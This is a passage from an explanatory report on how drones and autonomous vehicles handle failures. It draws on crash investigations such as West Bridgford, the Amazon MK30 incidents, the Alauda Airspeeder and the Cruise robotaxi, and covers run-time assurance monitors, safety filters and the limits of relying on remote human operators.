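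Restarting the motors could save such a drone only if done almost immediately. After two seconds the drone has fallen 20 m and is moving at about 20 metres per second. To stop in the remaining 46 m, its propellers must produce thrust equal to 1.4 times its weight. After three seconds it has only 22 m left and needs thrust of three times its weight. Multirotors commonly have about twice the thrust they need to hover, so one extra second can turn a recovery into a crash. The aircraft may also be tumbling, which makes recovery harder.

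#### Nine seconds over West Bridgford

A warning helps only if it leaves time for the action it recommends. At about 4.23 a.m. on 1 June 2026, police were searching for suspects in West Bridgford, near Nottingham, with a DJI Matrice 300, a quadrotor with folding arms that weighed more than 7 kg. The drone crashed, and UKNIP (2026), a news site, reported the AAIB's findings.

Just over four minutes into the flight, the controller displayed an instruction to land and check the sleeves that lock the arms. The drone was about 380 feet (116 m) up and 355 m away, and the pilot started to bring it back. Nine seconds later, the controller displayed a propulsion fault warning and an instruction to make a forced landing. The rear right arm had folded. The drone spun out of control and hit a residential street, scattering wreckage over about 20 m of road. Nobody was hurt.

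The table below assumes that the drone could descend at 5 metres per second and fly back at 15. These speeds are not findings from the investigation.

| Action | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Land directly below | 23 seconds |
| Fly back, descending on the way | 24 seconds |
| Fly back, then descend | 47 seconds |
| Fall without lift, ignoring air resistance | 5 seconds |

The drone could not have made a controlled landing in nine seconds. Even if it had started straight down at once, it would have been 71 m up when the arm folded. For a 7 kg aircraft, falling from that lower height would have reduced the energy of the fall from about 8,000 joules to 4,900, an amount that could still kill someone.

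The drone could have flown 135 m sideways in that time, perhaps far enough to get away from the street. But the pilot could not have known how long the arm would hold. If it had held for a minute, flying back to a known landing site, as the pilot tried to do, would have been the better choice.

The best time to deal with this fault was before take-off. DJI concluded that the arm had not been correctly installed. The pilot had positioned the arms at the start of the shift, but the checklist did not require anyone to check the locks before each flight. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M300* (2022) describes an earlier crash after an arm folded and notes previous reports of the same problem. The police force now requires a check of every arm before take-off.

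### Amazon's safe contingent landing

Amazon's MK30 has a more flexible way to land immediately. According to FLYING, the aircraft starts a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or in rare cases when several systems fail. It switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its sensors to look for a clear place to land. It doesn't need to reach a fixed landing site, but it must be able to sense the ground well and steer to the place it has picked. Three events between February 2025 and November 2026 show how important these two conditions are.

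#### The Pendleton test

On 21 February 2025, according to the NTSB, Amazon ran a deliberately difficult test of the procedure at its Oregon range. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hit the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned takeoff, began to oscillate and crashed.

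Nobody was hurt, and Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident. The NTSB closed the case on 9 May 2025 and gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

Descending was a reasonable response to a drone overhead, but it replaced the risk of hitting the drone with the risk of hitting the cart. A sideways move might have avoided both, if the software had known about the cart and the air beside the aircraft had been clear. Tests are meant to find such cases, and a closed range is the right place to run them.

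The second take-off is harder to explain, and the NTSB gave no reason for it. The software may never have registered the landing, the reverse of the false landings of December 2024. That could happen if, for example, the aircraft came to rest at an odd angle beside the cart. Damage from the collision could also have disrupted the controls.

#### Waco

On 18 November 2025 an Amazon MK30 drone hit a thin overhead internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas. The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* cites video in which the line catches one of the six propellers. The motors then shut down and the drone made what the newspaper calls a controlled descent. Nobody was hurt. Amazon said "This was not a crash" and that the drone had performed a safe contingent landing as designed.

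Part of this account is puzzling, because a hovering MK30 falls once all its motors stop. Either some of them kept running until it was close to the ground, or it was already so low that the drop did little damage. The difference matters because a software-controlled landing would probably work again in similar circumstances, whereas a lucky short drop might not.

The FAA opened an investigation. The NTSB did not, and told FLYING that the case was a "non-action event".

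#### Huntington Woods

The Michigan crash of 20 November 2026 began in almost the same way. An MK30 had just left a bottle of shampoo in a garden when it hit a fibre-optic cable. Jim Brennan, who lives at the house, told a local television station that he saw the drone come up under the wire. Mint quotes him as saying it then moved "like a sick bird". It lost a propeller, wobbled out of control and came down on a neighbour's garage.

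The drone also became tangled in power lines, according to the FAA's preliminary report. Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026) reports that the electricity company had to temporarily disconnect a line and that removing the drone took about three hours. Amazon said in its statement that the drone had "landed on a resident's garage".

A safe contingent landing is of limited use against a cable that the aircraft has not seen. The aircraft uses the same sensors to detect cables and to find a landing place, so a collision is a reason to doubt what they show. A drone caught on a wire also can't move freely to the place it has picked. The drone at Waco reached the ground anyway, but the one at Huntington Woods lost control first.

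The consequences could have been much worse. The MK30 weighs just under 80 pounds empty, according to Javed. A drone of that weight falling 5 m, a plausible height for a garden cable, hits the ground with almost 1,800 joules of energy, about 26 times the French limit. The neighbour, Logan Coomes, asked what would have happened on a summer night with his family in the garden.

Both drones had presumably come down past the cable without touching it. Climbing back along the same path might therefore be safer than climbing straight up from where the drone hovers to drop the parcel. Ordinary satellite navigation can be wrong by several metres, so the drone would need a more accurate way to retrace its path.

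In late November 2026, the FAA was still investigating the Michigan crash and had not named a cause. The NTSB was collecting information but had not decided whether to open a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026).

### The kill switch at Goodwood

Cutting the motors is the last resort because it needs the least equipment. But someone or something still has to give the command, and the command can fail to get through. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes such a failure on 4 July 2019, during a demonstration at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England by Alauda, an Australian company developing a racing aircraft to carry a person. The Airspeeder was a three-quarter-size uncrewed version, a quadrotor 3 m long and weighing 95 kg. About 200 guests were watching,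 most from a roof terrace.

Just over a minute after take-off, the aircraft was turning when it levelled off without a command. The pilot realised he had lost control, and a colleague tried the kill switch, which did nothing. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. After about four and a half minutes its battery ran out. It fell into a wheat field 40 m from a group of occupied houses, and nobody was hurt.

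#### Why it climbed

The Airspeeder had no satellite navigation, so it couldn't return home. If it lost the control link, its flight controller levelled the aircraft and froze the throttle at the last setting. This made it climb, probably because the throttle had been set for a turn. In a turn, a quadrotor leans over, so only part of its thrust holds it up. At a lean of 30 degrees, it needs about 15% more thrust than in level flight to keep its height. If the software then levels the aircraft without reducing the throttle, the extra thrust pushes it upwards.

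Freezing the throttle is one way to continue the flight, and it can be harmless for a second or two while the link recovers. In this case, the only time limit was the battery life.

#### Why the kill switch did not work

The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, which should have protected it from some faults in the main control link. To use it, a spotter typed a command into a laptop, and a transmitter hanging from a USB cable sent it to the aircraft. A relay (an electrically operated switch) on the aircraft was then supposed to open and cut power to the flight controller. Without commands from the controller, the motors would stop.

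The relay stayed closed unless a command opened it, so if the signal, the switch's battery or one of its wires failed, the flight controller kept its power and the motors kept running. The radio link also worked in only one direction, so the crew could not tell that it had failed until they tried to use it. Their successful test before take-off showed only that the switch worked on the ground at close range.

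Investigators found that the relay and a power lead had come off the circuit board in the wreckage. When they reattached both, the switch worked every time. The AAIB's update on its safety recommendations, *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2025), attributes the failure to a probable loss of signal. A break in the wiring during the flight would have had the same effect, and is plausible given the poor workmanship.

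#### The time limit on cutting power

Even a working switch would have been safe only for a few seconds. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, had limited the aircraft to a height of 20 m and a speed of 11 metres per second. A fall from 20 m takes about 2 seconds, so the distance the aircraft covers after the fault is:

distance = speed × (time to press the switch + 2 seconds)

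The display area had a 45 m buffer zone on the side facing the guests, whose terrace was 30 m beyond it. The AAIB calculated that the spotter had to act within 2.1 seconds to keep the wreckage inside the buffer, and within 4.8 seconds to keep it from reaching the terrace. At the higher display speed given in Alauda's safety document, 16.7 m/s, these times would have been 0.7 and 2.5 seconds. European guidance assumes that a person needs 2 seconds to react.

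Alauda's written procedure could not meet those times. After a loss of signal, the pilot was to repeat the word "dark" over the radio while the spotters looked for people nearby. He would then move closer to try to regain the connection, and would say "kill" only if that failed. These steps make sense for an aircraft that hovers when it loses its link, but this one kept flying. Once it had drifted away from the aerodrome, a delayed kill command could have dropped the 95 kg aircraft on a house.

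A safer switch would cut the power unless it kept receiving a signal. It would have stopped the motors soon after the kill-switch link failed, but it would also have let a brief radio dropout bring down a healthy aircraft. Waiting one second before cutting the power would prevent this for the shortest dropouts, but would use up 11 m of the buffer. That trade-off is worthwhile over an empty display area, but neither kind of switch makes it safe to fly over a crowd.

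The CAA reached a similar conclusion, telling the AAIB in December 2021 that it was unlikely to accept a safety device triggered by a radio signal, and that only systems that fail safe or activate when the link is lost would be acceptable. The AAIB had also asked the CAA to require radio surveys and review them before such flights. The CAA instead issued guidance on keeping records, and the AAIB closed that recommendation with the rating "Not Adequate".

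### A fallback that followed a wrong diagnosis

A machine that chooses among several actions first has to work out what has happened. A road accident shows the danger of getting this wrong more clearly than any of the drone crashes, because the vehicle had already stopped when it chose the wrong action.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a human-driven car. The other car hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the taxi's path. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used the investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

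| Seconds after the taxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

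The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, and she was severely injured. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a second paper on the accident, adds that the software did not recognise her body as the cause of the slip, and that her legs were partly visible to a side camera throughout.

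Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, which is how the software had classified the accident. A car that stays in a traffic lane after such an impact can cause another collision, and San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise's cars blocking roads and emergency crews. The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal.

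Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's collision software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise changed the software and said that with the update the taxi would have stayed where it was.

That correction removes one wrong diagnosis, but there may be others. Koopman recommends a broader safeguard: once the taxi lost track of a pedestrian it had probably hit, it should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving again. This safeguard doesn't depend on the software identifying the type of impact correctly, but the taxi would block the lane until the operator had looked.

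The same safeguard would have suited the MK30 in the February 2025 test, when the drone hit something, ended up on the ground and then took off again. A drone can use the safeguard only after landing, since waiting in the air for approval drains the battery and may give a damaged part time to fail. Even on the ground, the safeguard needs an exception for places such as a busy road or railway line, where staying put may be more dangerous than moving.

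## How does a simple trusted controller take over from a complex one?

A fallback action needs something to start it and something to fly the aircraft during it. If the complex software that runs the mission does both, a mistake in it can disable the fallback too. Run-time assurance gives both jobs to simpler software. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a monitor watches it and can pass control to a backup controller. Engineers can then focus most of their proofs and tests on the monitor and the backup, which are small enough to check thoroughly.

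### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, called Simplex, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha explained the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is complicated and so may contain mistakes, and a slow one that is simple enough to prove correct. Checking whether a list is in order is easy, so a computer can run the fast program first and use the slow one only if the result fails the check. N-version programming depends on separate teams making different mistakes, but Simplex doesn't, because the simple program can always override the complex one.

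*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes the arrangement on a drone. The complex controller and the backup both receive the sensor data and calculate commands throughout the flight. The monitor compares the aircraft's state with a set of limits, and a switch sends one of the two commands to the motors. In normal flight, the switch sends the complex controller's command because that controller performs better.

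In *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues describe a version they built at the University of Kansas. The complex controller ran on a four-core computer under Linux, an operating system with more than 15 million lines of code. The backup ran on an Arduino, a cheap circuit board with one slow processor and no operating system. In a simulated flight that used the real electronics, they shut down the complex controller, and the backup took over. Their monitor could detect a crashed program, a lost connection, a late command or an output that was not a valid number, but not a valid command that was dangerous, such as one for a steady dive towards the ground.

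In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for keeping drones with complex functions within safe limits. The complex function can be software, such as a neural network, that engineers cannot verify by the usual aviation methods, provided that a verified monitor can detect trouble and start a verified recovery. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites the standard as industry support for guarding learned software with conventional software.

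The approach also lets engineers update the complex controller without repeating the safety proof, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They add that even with run-time assurance, designers still need some confidence in the complex controller. Following a standard architecture does not show that the designer has chosen the right limits.

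### The last moment to switch

A monitor that waits until the aircraft breaks a limit will switch too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, but no driver could prevent the crash. They call the states that break no limit the constraint set, where a state includes speed and attitude as well as position. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which a controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on.

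Control must therefore pass to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft inside the safe set. For an altitude floor, the height this takes is:

height needed = descent speed × delay + (descent speed)² ÷ (2 × pull-up)

Suppose the backup can pull up with a net upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, roughly what a multirotor can manage with twice the thrust it needs to hover. If the aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second and the backup takes half a second to act, the aircraft loses 10 metres during the delay and another 20 during the pull-up, so the monitor must switch to the backup at least 30 metres above the floor. If the monitor waits until 25 metres, the aircraft is still above the floor but will go 5 metres below it whatever the backup does.

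| Descent speed | Pull-up | Delay | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10 + 20 = 30 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m/s² | 1.5 s | 30 + 20 = 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 10 + 40 = 50 m |
| 40 m/s | 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 20 + 80 = 100 m |

The delay includes the wait for the monitor's next check, the switch, and the time the motors or control surfaces take to respond. The monitor must also allow for error in the altitude estimate. If the estimate can be 5 m too high, the monitor must switch at an estimated 35 m instead of 30 m. The third row shows the effect of damage. If the aircraft lost half its ability to pull up, a backup designed for a healthy aircraft would start 20 m too late.

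A short formula is enough to enforce a minimum altitude, but there may be no such formula for an aircraft turning near hills. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state, many times a second. The state is safe if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a flight condition the aircraft can maintain, such as a hover or a level circle. A longer simulation can identify more states as safe, but it gives errors in the model more time to grow.

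In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace the advance proof that the backup is safe with checks during operation, which allows a neural network to serve as the backup. In one of their case studies, such networks prevented collisions in modelled groups of F-16 fighters, despite occasionally producing unsafe commands.

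The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. If it switches back as soon as the danger has passed, the complex controller may repeat the command that caused the first switch, and control will flip back and forth. To prevent this, a designer can make the backup keep control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, such as having flown level for several seconds.

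### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Switching completely to the simple controller can interrupt a task when a small correction would have been enough. A safety filter instead changes the complex controller's command only as much as safety requires.

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h(x), which turns the aircraft's state x into a single number. The number is positive when the aircraft is safe, zero at the boundary of the safe set and negative outside it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy this condition:

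dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it gets closer to zero, and at zero it must not fall. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

If h is the height above the floor in metres and α is 0.5 per second, the fastest permitted descent, αh, is 20 metres per second at 40 m, 10 at 20 m and 1 at 2 m. If the complex controller commands a descent of 20 metres per second at 30 m, the filter reduces it to 15. The filter would leave a command to descend at 10 unchanged.

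An aircraft following this rule slows down more gently but starts at 40 m, whereas one that pulled up at the full 10 metres per second squared could wait until 20 m if there were no delay. A larger α allows a later start, but with α at 1 the aircraft would have to slow down at 20 metres per second squared, twice what it can manage. Designers therefore have to choose h and α to suit what the aircraft can do, for example by defining h as the height minus the stopping distance.

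### Flight tests on a modified F-16

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested a related filter on VISTA, an F-16 modified for trying out new control software. They believe it was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits the filter enforced.

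The backup manoeuvre was a level turn through 180 degrees. The software predicted where this turn would take the aircraft and used the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. It then mixed the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Inside the safe set, the backup's share is λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant the designers choose. If β is 0.1, the share is 5% when h is 30, 37% when h is 10 and 100% when h is zero. This filter needs less computing than filters that calculate the smallest possible correction or apply the −αh condition directly. It does neither, but Singletary and colleagues cite a proof that it still keeps the aircraft in the safe set in the mathematical model. For the load limits, the software simply capped the command.

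| Limits tested | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load went over the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Floor of 18,700 feet and ceiling of 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through each | The aircraft stayed between them but bobbed up and down near a limit |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew alongside it |
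| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, nose down | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up |
| Geofence, floor and load | Tried repeatedly to break them during a 10-minute test | The geofence and floor held, with the load slightly over its limit at times |

Singletary and colleagues report complete success in all 14 tests, which somewhat overstates the result because the load crossed its limit. They attribute the excess to their simple model of how the aircraft responds to commands, and suggest adding a margin or using a better model. The bobbing occurred because the software repeatedly shifted control between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup more control near the limit would reduce it, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there. The filter also intervened well before the aircraft reached the floor, restricting the pilot more than necessary.

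The model treats the aircraft as a single point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points exactly along the flight path. These simplifications were good enough for limits set thousands of metres above the ground. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. A fixed-wing aircraft that becomes too slow can stall, so a filter can keep the aircraft within every limit and still put it at risk of stalling.

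The method is meant to work with learned controllers too, but these tests used only human commands. A faulty neural network might change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick. Singletary also has a commercial interest in the result as chief executive of 3Laws, which develops safety software for robots.

### Ground collision avoidance in service

The best operational evidence comes from an older system that switches control completely. The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16s since autumn 2014. It compares the predicted path of a recovery manoeuvre with a stored terrain map. If the path would cut into the terrain or a safety buffer above it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is clear.

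In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is persuasive evidence that the system saved the aircraft, because an unconscious pilot could not have done so. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This count does not give a success rate, because it leaves out any crashes that the system should have prevented but did not.

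The designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because pilots could turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false activation would probably make them do so. A 1995 study had therefore measured how late pilots would be comfortable starting a recovery. Pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, pulled up when they felt they had to, and rated the timing and their anxiety. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft diving vertically at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres of height in that time.

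An uncrewed aircraft could use the same manoeuvre, but it could not copy all of the design. Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when equipment the system depends on has failed. An F-16 still has a pilot flying it at those times, but an uncrewed aircraft would need another backup to avoid gaps in protection.

### Faults and hazards outside the monitor's reach

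A monitor often uses the same state estimate as the controller it checks, so an error in the estimate can mislead both. If the monitor should switch controllers at 30 m but the height estimate is 40 m too high, the aircraft will hit the ground while the estimate still reads 40 m. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise argue that, when perception is learned, checking an action against a wrong model of the world gives no protection. Even Auto GCAS could be dangerous with bad data. Hobbs and colleagues note that if the inertial navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so separate checks have to detect the failure and block the manoeuvre.

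The natural remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, preferably ones that work on a different principle, since identical sensors often fail together. If the main height estimate comes from lidar, the monitor could use a barometer. But the two will sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, so a monitor that always acts on the lower height will raise more false alarms.

Independent sensors don't help with a hazard the designers left out, such as a crane missing from the monitor's terrain map. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of work on road vehicles, describes the events that planners prepare for as mostly "known unknowns", such as a sensor failure at an unknown time. Methods for physical hazards often come with mathematical guarantees, but designers still rely mainly on tests for unfamiliar scenes.

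Zheng and colleagues also contrast planning for several possibilities at once with starting a fallback after the vehicle detects a problem. A drone could plan for several possibilities by choosing a route that always keeps an empty field within gliding distance. It could then land there after a motor failure, a battery failure or a failure nobody had listed, as long as it could still glide and steer. This would make the route longer, and over a city there may be no such route.

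Two safety rules can also require opposite actions. Pulling up protects an aircraft from a hillside but may bring it closer to another aircraft above. The Amazon MK30 that descended to avoid a drone in the February 2025 test hit a cart below. The VISTA tests avoided this problem because a level turn can satisfy a floor, a ceiling and a geofence at once. Singletary and colleagues left avoiding other aircraft to later work.

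Designers can reduce conflicts between safety rules by counting a state as safe only if a single manoeuvre can satisfy every rule. The monitor then switches to the simple controller earlier, before the rules conflict. This works for fixed obstacles, but another aircraft can still create a conflict by turning unexpectedly, so designers must also specify which rule the software should break first.

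Earlier switching requires wider margins, which can rule out useful flight. Many countries keep small drones below about 120 m. A drone that can climb or descend at 20 metres per second, with a delay of 1.5 seconds, needs a margin of 50 m above the ground and about the same below the ceiling, leaving only 20 m to fly in. A fixed worst-case margin is therefore a poor choice. If the monitor recalculates the margin from the actual speed, a drone descending at 5 metres per second needs only about 9 m.

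### Guarding learned software

Some researchers try to make the learned software trustworthy through better training and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour what they call the dependability perspective, which places as little trust in that software as possible. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a failure is extremely rare, and that nobody understands the inner workings of a large neural network well enough to supply the missing evidence, whereas an engineer can fully understand a simple guard.

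A clear example is an uncrewed aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a geofence. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so neither the monitor nor the backup needs learned software. A system that avoids thin cables is much harder to build this way, because detecting a cable in a camera image may require a neural network. A simple obstacle sensor might work without one, but it would probably miss some cables and react to harmless leaves.

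Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the complex controller and the simple one, as nuclear power stations do. In a power station, one system runs the plant, a second keeps it within safe operating limits, and a third shuts it down if the second fails. On a drone, the middle layer could use learned perception to steer away from anything that might be an obstacle, without having to identify it. A simple verified guard would take over only if the drone still got too close.

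If a complex controller leads a drone into danger once every 100 hours and the middle layer resolves 99 of every 100 such cases, the simple guard acts once every 10,000 hours. A crude response, such as an immediate landing, is then easier to accept. But the final protection still depends on the simple guard. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the failure rates of two learned systems as if they were independent.

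This is a good argument for guarding learned software wherever a simple sensor can measure the danger, as with height, position and speed. It is weaker for small obstacles and people on the ground, where better perception may prevent more accidents than another guard. Guards and better perception can also be combined, since the guard has to intervene less often when the network is more reliable.

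### A swarm that works around a damaged drone

In most designs, the backup protects one aircraft and abandons the aircraft's task. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues propose a way for a group of search-and-rescue drones to continue their mission when one of them fails (*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, 2026). Each drone carries a monitor on separate hardware. The monitor rates the drone's navigation, propulsion and communication as nominal, degraded or failed, and the drone sends these ratings to the others.

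The planning software uses the ratings to assign tasks. A drone with degraded propulsion gets an infinite penalty for any task that requires agility, so it is never assigned one. It gets only a limited penalty for relaying radio messages, so it can still do that. If a drone's navigation has failed, it lands and the others divide its search area.

Giacomossi and colleagues describe an example in which one motor on a six-rotor drone loses 40% of its thrust. The monitor has 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and another 50 to limit the drone's speed and change how it uses its motors. The other drones receive the drone's new rating within 200 milliseconds of the fault and agree on new tasks within 500.

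The target is less than one uncontrolled crash in 10 million flight hours for each drone. The calculation assumes that the flight computer has a dangerous fault once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor itself fails dangerously once in 100 million:

10⁻⁴ × (share of faults missed) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

The monitor must therefore catch more than 99.91% of the faults. If the flight computer were ten times less reliable, the monitor would have to catch more than 99.991%.

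Giacomossi and colleagues have analysed this design on paper but have not built the hardware, verified the software or flown the system. Their 99.91% figure is a requirement, not a measured result. The added equipment limits the design to drones of more than about 10 kg.

The timing also looks tight. For a severe motor fault on a 10 kg drone, they estimate that the monitor has 80 to 150 milliseconds before the drone tips beyond recovery. Their example values put the limit at about 93 milliseconds, slightly less than the 100 milliseconds the design allows. A milder fault, such as a 40% loss of one motor's thrust in a hover, would leave almost 300 milliseconds.

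The calculation also assumes that the monitor and the mission-planning computer fail independently, and Giacomossi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared power supply or clock could break that assumption. The monitor and the flight computer might not fail independently either. If 1% of the flight computer's dangerous faults also disabled the monitor, the drone would have at least one uncontrolled crash per million flight hours, ten times the target.

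## Does a human on the link make failure safer?

Monitors and backup controllers protect an aircraft from the hazards their designers anticipated. Many designs leave other hazards to a person at a control station, who follows the flight over a radio link. That person may recognise a situation nobody planned for, such as a crane on the route, but must do so from a screen, after a delay, and sometimes while watching other aircraft.

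A human on the link helps most when an emergency lasts for minutes and the operator is already following the flight. It helps much less when the emergency lasts for seconds or when many aircraft need help at once.

In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly call a person who stands by to intervene a "safety function". They argue that designers must show that this function works reliably, as they would for a piece of equipment, and that discussions of autonomy often skip this step. Suppose a fleet has one emergency per 1,000 flight hours that would end in a crash without help, and operators prevent nine out of ten of these crashes. The fleet then has one crash per 10,000 hours, which is a tenfold improvement but still far from the one per billion hours that European rules require of air taxis.

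### Five tasks and a delay

In an emergency, a remote operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, send the right command and wait for the link to carry it.

Whether a remote crew notices a failure depends on what the control station shows. CHIRP, a British scheme for confidential aviation safety reports, describes a test flight in Wales during which the engine stopped. The crew's telemetry display did not include the generator warning, because nobody had selected it. The remote pilot saw that the engine had stopped while the aircraft was 1,000 feet above the airfield, and took over from the station operator. The aircraft landed just past the edge of the airfield with minor damage.

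A message on the screen may not be enough either. The police pilot at Poole, whose drone drifted away in a strong wind, had received a battery message that included "land as soon as possible". CHIRP's *Know your drone* reprints the investigators' finding that he did not notice those words, perhaps because the message disappeared too quickly. The investigators recommended an audible alert.

Adding displays has limits. *GroundWatch* (Turner, Quach and colleagues, 2025), the manual for NASA's ground-station software, lists ten status displays for one aircraft in flight, including motor health, link performance and the population below. Someone supervising 20 aircraft this way would have 200 displays to watch. Software can pick out the ones that matter, but then the operator will notice only what the software picks.

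Most measurements of how long people need to take over from automation come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. Remote operators may need longer because, unlike drivers, they cannot feel the vehicle move or look out of its window.

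The table assumes that an operator needs 30 seconds to notice, understand and decide.

| Emergency | Time available | Time left after 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Multirotor loses all power at 100 m | 5 to 6 seconds | None |
| Folding arm at West Bridgford, from first warning to loss of control | 9 seconds | None |
| False landing of Watchkeeper WK006, from "on ground" to the start of the flare | Almost 57 seconds | 27 seconds |
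| Small fixed-wing drone loses its engine at 100 m | About 1 minute | 30 seconds, or 450 m of gliding |
| MQ-9 loses its engine, August 2025 | Nearly 10 minutes | Over 9 minutes |

The link also adds delay. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 km above the equator, so a radio signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come down. The command and the returning video each make this trip, so the operator waits at least 0.48 seconds to see a command's effect. Encoding the video and passing data through ground networks add more delay, and published accounts of Reaper flights usually put the total at one to two seconds.

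A delay of that length hardly matters when the operator is choosing a landing site, but it can make hand-flying dangerous. If an aircraft rocks from side to side every three seconds and each correction takes effect 1.5 seconds late, the correction arrives half a cycle out of step and makes the rocking worse. Designers avoid this by having the on-board computer keep the aircraft steady. The US Air Force has also traditionally used a second crew near the runway to fly Reaper take-offs and landings over a direct radio link.

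A second crew means a handover, which can itself go wrong. CHIRP advises pilots to use a spoken check and challenge when passing control and to practise it regularly. If the controller has switches that are easy to knock, the new pilot should check the settings just before taking over.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the person standing by may be badly prepared. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand, so the operator is left with the tasks that designers found too difficult or did not foresee. The operator also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

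Automation makes both jobs harder. People lose manual skills they don't use, and operators who are out of practice tend to overcorrect. They also learn how a process behaves by controlling it, and need time to build a picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Constant monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because even a motivated person can't watch a quiet display for rare events for more than about half an hour.

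Bainbridge recommended displays that help operators follow what the automation is doing, rather than an end to automation. She also recommended regular manual work or simulator practice, but nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so training has to cover general ways of working out what is wrong. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the most spending on training.

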